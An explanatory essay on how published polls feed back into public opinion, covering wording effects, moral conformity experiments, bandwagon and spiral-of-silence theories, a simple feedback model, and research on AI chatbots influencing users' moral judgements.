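Interviewers sometimes record an answer wrongly, and some panel surveys remind people what they said last time. Ordinary pollsters don't swap people's answers, but a dishonest organiser could use false reminders to shift opinion without offering any argument.

### Thought or commitment

People who answer more consistently after repeated interviews may have thought the question through, or they may just be repeating whatever they happened to say first. Their answers would look the same either way. Asking for reasons may not help, since the people in the park gave fluent reasons for positions they had never taken.

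To tell the two apart, researchers would have to randomise the first answer, or at least randomly influence it, and measure how long the influence lasts. Strandberg and colleagues came close, but they altered the record of people's answers, which seldom happens in real polls. Gallup's two wordings would make a more realistic test. One group would answer the "painless means" question, a second the "commit suicide" question, and a third neither. Some weeks later, all three would answer a neutral question twice, a few days apart.

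If the first two groups were steadier than the third and gave similar answers to each other, thought would be the better explanation. If they were steadier but their answers still differed in the direction of the wording they had first seen, many people would have been sticking to an answer that the wording had led them to give. The word "suicide" might also stay in people's minds whether or not they answered, so two more groups should read the questions without answering. If the neutral question then showed a 5-point gap between the groups that had answered and a 1-point gap between those that had only read, commitment would account for about 4 points. Measuring even one of these gaps to within 3 points would take more than 2,000 people in each group.

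Different wordings could leave a lasting gap in people's answers even if people think about the question. Someone who says yes because of the wording may spend the next month thinking of good reasons for that answer.

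## What publishing the result does to later answers

A single interview seems to have little effect on the person interviewed, but a published result also reaches people who weren't polled. When Ipsos reports that 68% of Britons would let a doctor prescribe a fatal medicine under strict conditions, readers learn what others think, and some may change what they believe or what they are willing to say. The next poll records those changes and is published in turn. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra (2014) call people's shift towards the majority view a *bandwagon effect*. This shift can make an inaccurate poll result accurate after it is published.

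People may treat a published poll result as evidence because they think so many people are unlikely to be wrong. Psychologists call this informational influence. People may also go along with the majority because disagreeing is uncomfortable, which is called normative influence. A person reading a poll alone has little to fear from the majority, but someone raising a hand at a village meeting may feel both kinds of influence.

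### Following a group on moral questions

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after several actors had given an obviously wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in 2023 and found the same rate. The rate was slightly higher (38%) when the actors gave opinions on political statements. The participants in the 2023 study were university students, according to PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023), so other people might conform more or less.

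*Morality and conformity* (Kundu and Cummins, 2013) applied Asch's method to moral dilemmas. People who answered alongside actors found acceptable acts less permissible if the actors objected to them, and unacceptable acts more permissible if the actors approved. Paruzel-Czachura et al. (2024) tried the method on video calls with 120 adults, half of whom answered alone and half after four actors. On eight dilemmas, the actors all gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. Answers moved toward the actors' on all eight, by an average of 14 percentage points, although only four of the shifts were statistically significant. Nobody who answered alone would kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, but 15% of those who had heard the actors approve of it would.

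These participants spoke aloud with the others watching, whereas newspaper readers see only a number, and that difference may matter a good deal. According to Paruzel-Czachura and her co-authors, an earlier team found conformity when people answered aloud beside actors, but not when they read the actors' answers on a screen and typed their own.

Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, tested something closer to reading a poll. In two experiments, with 91 and 392 participants, they told people what percentage of others had chosen each answer to ten dilemmas. People moved towards majorities that refused to sacrifice one person for several, but not towards majorities that accepted the sacrifice. Bostyn and Roets suggested that this is because we trust people who stick to moral rules more than people who calculate consequences. If people generally responded this way,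 published polls would push opinion towards strict rules when a majority held them, but not as strongly in the other direction when a majority rejected them.

The asymmetry has not replicated well. *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity* (Fedorov, 2024) reports three similar experiments in Russia. In the first two, with 72 and 130 people, the asymmetry was reversed. People who read that 75 to 85% of others approved of an act approved of about one more act out of every twelve than people who read no figures. Reading that a similar majority disapproved made no clear difference.

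Fedorov suspects that this result reflects where people started. They typically approved of only four acts in twelve, so approval had less room to fall than to rise. Rough arithmetic supports him. A report of 80% approval is about 47 points above their usual rate of one third, and it raised approval by 9 points, about a fifth of the distance. A report of 80% disapproval means 20% approval, which is only 13 points below the usual rate. Approval fell by 2.6 points, also a fifth of the distance, though a drop that small can't be distinguished from chance in samples of this size. So people may have responded equally to both majorities. In the third experiment, with 143 people, Fedorov reported majorities against whichever answer was already more common, and people moved in both directions. Answers shifted on 11 of the 18 dilemmas with such a majority, and on none of the nine where the reported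 figures were close to half.

Bostyn and Roets's asymmetry could also arise because different kinds of people disagree with each majority. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had people rate moral decisions before and after seeing others' ratings. After checking the method with 363 participants, they tested 346 more and found that those inclined to judge by consequences conformed more. A rule-following majority would have to win over these people, so their readiness to conform could produce the asymmetry even if nobody trusted one majority more than the other. Marginal Revolution's *Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022) asks whether such people are really more conformist or just share a method that leads to a definite answer, as people doing the same sum do.

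Bostyn and Roets also asked for people's judgements only after showing them the percentages, so nobody could tell who had changed an answer. *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* (Hennig, Rebholz and Hütter, 2023) describes a plan to retest the effect by asking 389 British residents for their judgements before and after they saw other people's. The design presents some dilemmas without that information, which is essential because many people change their answers to dilemmas anyway.

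Strong convictions give some protection against majority opinion, but perhaps less than people expect. Aramovich (2011) and two colleagues describe an earlier study in which people with a moral basis for their view said they would act against the campus majority but did not. In their own experiment, the three researchers put opponents of torture among peers who supported it, and the opponents with the strongest moral conviction changed their views least.

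### From conformity to polls

Rothschild and Malhotra tested for a bandwagon effect on policies by giving people in a national sample different figures for public support. People shown higher figures supported the policies more, though the size of the effect depended on the issue. *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (Toff, 2018) provides more evidence that reporting policy preferences can reinforce them under some conditions.

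The Norwegian political scientist Sveinung Arnesen found no such loop overall in an experiment he describes in LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018). Some respondents saw how others had answered questions about refugees and vaccination, and their opinions were similar to those of respondents who did not. However, people who changed their estimate of others' views after seeing the vaccination poll also tended to move towards the majority. This is weaker evidence than the overall comparison, because people who take a poll seriously may differ from those who ignore it.

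The two results are easier to reconcile if people change their answers when a poll result surprises them. An experimenter can tell people that a policy has much more support than they thought, but a real poll often confirms what readers already believed, so they have no reason to change their answers. This would also help explain why years of headlines about public support for assisted dying have had so little visible effect on the British figures.

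It is still unclear why people sometimes follow polls. Malhotra and Rothschild ask whether they want to be on the winning side or take public support as a sign that a policy is good. Only the second motive would make much sense for someone answering alone.

Online votes may be easier to sway than polls, because each voter sees the running total. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether earlier votes influence later ones on a news site where readers vote comments up or down (*Social influence bias*, 2013). Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 comments a single false vote as soon as they appeared. A false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final score by 25% on average. A false down-vote had no lasting effect because later readers corrected it. The effect of the up-vote lasted partly because the site never reset the count.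 A pollster who draws a new sample each time does reset the count, but the earlier results can still influence the new respondents.

### Agreement without accuracy

People may follow a published majority because they think it is probably right, but doing so does not necessarily make their answers more accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of seeing others' answers with 144 Swiss students in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). The students estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a given year, and revised each estimate four times for money. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw the average of their group of twelve, and some saw all twelve estimates. Those who saw others' estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

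In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, however, estimates did improve. People in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds, and the typical individual's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8. But individual guesses can improve without the group's average improving. If one person guesses 40 and another 80, and both move to 60, each is closer to a true value of 62, but their average is still 60. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They conclude that influence can help or harm, depending on how the first guesses are spread and how far influence is concentrated in a few people.

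*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that when people share an error, convergence draws them more tightly around the wrong value, and their agreement looks like a reason to believe it. The paper proposes using individuals' resistance to influence to improve the group's estimate. This is sensible for guessing weights, where someone who knows the answer has no reason to change their guess. On moral questions, though, a person may resist because she has thought hard about the matter or because she ignores other people's views.

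Publishing a poll result could lead a group to converge on the wrong moral answer without anyone noticing. Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong (2020), in *Moral conformity and its philosophical lessons*, argue that people often conform on moral questions because they want to be right, and that doing so makes their judgements unreliable. Deferring to a published result also makes later agreement weaker evidence. Suppose one poll finds 55% support for a policy and the next finds 60%. If the extra five points came from people who trusted the first poll, the increase is not further evidence for the policy.

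### What people say and what they think

Conformity can also change what people say without changing their views. Alshaalan's (2022) thesis describes an experiment in which preschool children repeated their classmates' wrong answers in public but gave the right ones in private. Adults do something similar on moral questions. Keshmirian and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge dilemmas privately, then as a group of four or five, then privately again. The groups accepted more sacrifices for the greater good than the same people did in private, before or afterwards.

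The economist Timur Kuran calls it *preference falsification* when people misstate what they want because of social pressure. Unlike people who answer strategically, they only want to avoid trouble. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argues that preference falsification can keep an unpopular government in power for decades, because opponents who hide their views can't tell how many others are doing the same. He thinks this is why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

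The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann had proposed in 1974 that the same thing happens in democracies. In her theory, which she called the *spiral of silence*, people fear isolation, so they watch which opinions are gaining ground. Those who feel outnumbered speak less, which makes their side look smaller than it is and leads more of them to stay quiet. She tested willingness to speak by asking people whether they would discuss a subject with a stranger who raised it on a long train journey.

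The evidence for the first step is positive but weak. Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan pooled 17 surveys in 1997 and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between feeling that others agree and being willing to speak. A 2018 meta-analysis by Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 people and found a correlation of 0.10. If half of all people are willing to speak, that means roughly 55% of those who feel supported and 45% of those who feel outnumbered. The effect was much stronger in conversations with family, friends and neighbours, whose disapproval matters more than a stranger's. But most of these studies asked people at one moment what they would do, so they don't show that silence leads to more silence over time, as the spiral of silence theory claims.

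An anonymous poll should suffer less from this than a conversation does, though people may still hesitate to tell an interviewer something shameful. Researchers can get around this with a *list experiment*. Half the sample reads four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with, while the other half does the same with a sensitive statement added. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted it. Comparing this figure with the answers to a direct question gives an idea of how much people are hiding. The method needs a large sample to detect small amounts of falsification.

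### When a published figure corrects a mistake

If people hide a view that most of them share, publishing an accurate figure can help them. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this in Riyadh with 500 married men aged 18 to 35, in sessions with others from their neighbourhood. When asked privately, 87% said women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others in the room had agreed.

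The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session, then offered all the men a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up to a job-matching service. Among the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the first group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the second. The share of wives working outside the home had not clearly risen.

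This is a bandwagon effect in a sense, since a published majority changed what people did. But most of the men already held the majority view, so the figure mainly corrected their beliefs about their neighbours. The benefit depended on the figure being accurate and on the men having answered honestly. If they had told the researchers what they thought their neighbours wanted to hear, publishing the answers would have reinforced their mistaken beliefs.

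### A simple model of the loop

Whether an error in a published figure fades or lasts depends on how strongly people respond to the figure. The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that a pollster publishes one figure a year, and that each extra point in it raises the next year's share of supporters by *s* points. If *x*ₜ is the true share of people who say yes in year *t*, and *b*ₜ is the error in that year's figure, then

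*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* + *s*(*x*ₜ + *b*ₜ),

where *a* stands for everything else that affects people's answers. If *s* is below 1 and the figures are accurate, the share settles at *a*/(1 − *s*).

A single error of *b* points raises the share by *sb* the next year, *s*²*b* the year after and so on, so its effect fades as long as *s* is below 1. If the pollster makes the same error every year, the effect persists because each new error adds to what remains of the earlier ones. Solving *x* = *a* + *s*(*x* + *b*) for *x* shows that the share settles *sb*/(1 − *s*) points higher than it would have without the error.

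| Response to each published point (*s*) | What is left of a single 10-point error after three years | Lasting shift from a 2-point error every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 1.3 points | 2 points |
| 0.8 | 5.1 points | 8 points |

When *s* is 0.8, the published figure ends up 10 points too high, of which 8 are real change and 2 are the original error. Someone who checked the poll against a referendum would find only the 2-point error, because people's actual answers would already have moved by the other 8 points.

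The experiments suggest that *s* is much lower than that. In Fedorov's first two, people moved about a fifth of the way from their usual rate of approval to the published one. On the video calls, they moved about 17% of the way from the rate among people who answered alone to the actors' unanimous answer, and the fraction was the same in both directions. These estimates assume that people would otherwise have expected others to answer much as they did, which nobody measured. The experiments also used stories that few participants cared about, and recorded answers immediately after people learned what others thought. A poll that someone read months ago, on a question they have argued over for years, probably has less influence, and in Arnesen's experiment there was no overall influence. But people may see the same figure many times, which could increase its effect.

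With *s* at 0.2, small errors hardly matter, but loaded wording can produce large ones. Gallup's two questions about assisted dying, for example, gave results 19 points apart. If the pollster published a figure that was 19 points too high every year, and people saw no other, support would settle almost 5 points higher (0.2 × 19/0.8 = 4.75), which could decide a close referendum.

If *s* is above 1, even a tiny error grows. Support can't pass 100%, so *s* can't stay above 1 across the whole scale, but it might over part of the range if many people are waiting for enough others to speak first. In Kuran's example, ten people secretly oppose a government. One speaks out whatever happens. Two will join once 20% of the group is speaking, and the next six need 30%, 40% and so on up to 80%. The last needs 100%. Public opposition therefore stays at 10%. If a fabricated poll put it at 20%, the two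 who need 20% would speak, raising the real figure to 30%. That would bring in the next person, and so on until nine were speaking, and they would keep speaking even if the poll were then corrected.

Nobody in Kuran's example changes their mind, so the false poll exposes a majority that already existed. But by the same reasoning, a false report that everyone has abandoned a view could silence the people who still hold it.

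### AI systems that talk to the people polled

An AI system trained on a population's values can discuss them with each person separately, whereas a newspaper only prints a figure. AI companies have already asked the public how their models should behave, and those models then answer moral questions for millions of people. If users' views shift towards the model's and the company later polls them again, the results will partly reflect the model's influence. In the mathematical model of this feedback loop, *b* is the gap between what people value and the values the system expresses, and *s* is how far users' views move towards the system's.

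Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones. In their mathematical model and simulations, people learn from an AI system that learns from them, and when trust in both directions is strong enough, the whole group can become certain of something false. This corresponds to a high value of *s*. They also examined real ChatGPT conversations and found that the range of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a new version also attracts different users with different tasks, and people can ask about fewer things without agreeing more about right and wrong.

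Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) found more direct evidence that a chatbot can influence moral judgements (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*). They asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers before asking for their own judgement. People tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. So a company can't find out how much its system influences people by asking them whether it did.

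More recent systems are much more persuasive. In a 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg's team found that between a third and a half of the change in political opinion remained after a month. These systems were used to persuade, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't, so the results show more about what a company or government could do deliberately than about what happens in everyday use.

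The same influence might correct mistakes if a system told people accurately what their neighbours thought, as the researchers did in Riyadh. But a system trained on what people say in public would repeat any views they only pretended to hold, including to people who privately disagreed and hoped to hear that someone agreed with them.

A pollster can measure the influence of a published figure by showing the last result to a random half of the sample before asking the question. The influence of an AI system's answers is harder to measure, because many respondents will already have talked to the system, and those who haven't may differ in other ways. A company could randomly vary its system's answers to a contested question and survey users some weeks later, but it would then be changing some people's moral views to measure the system's influence.
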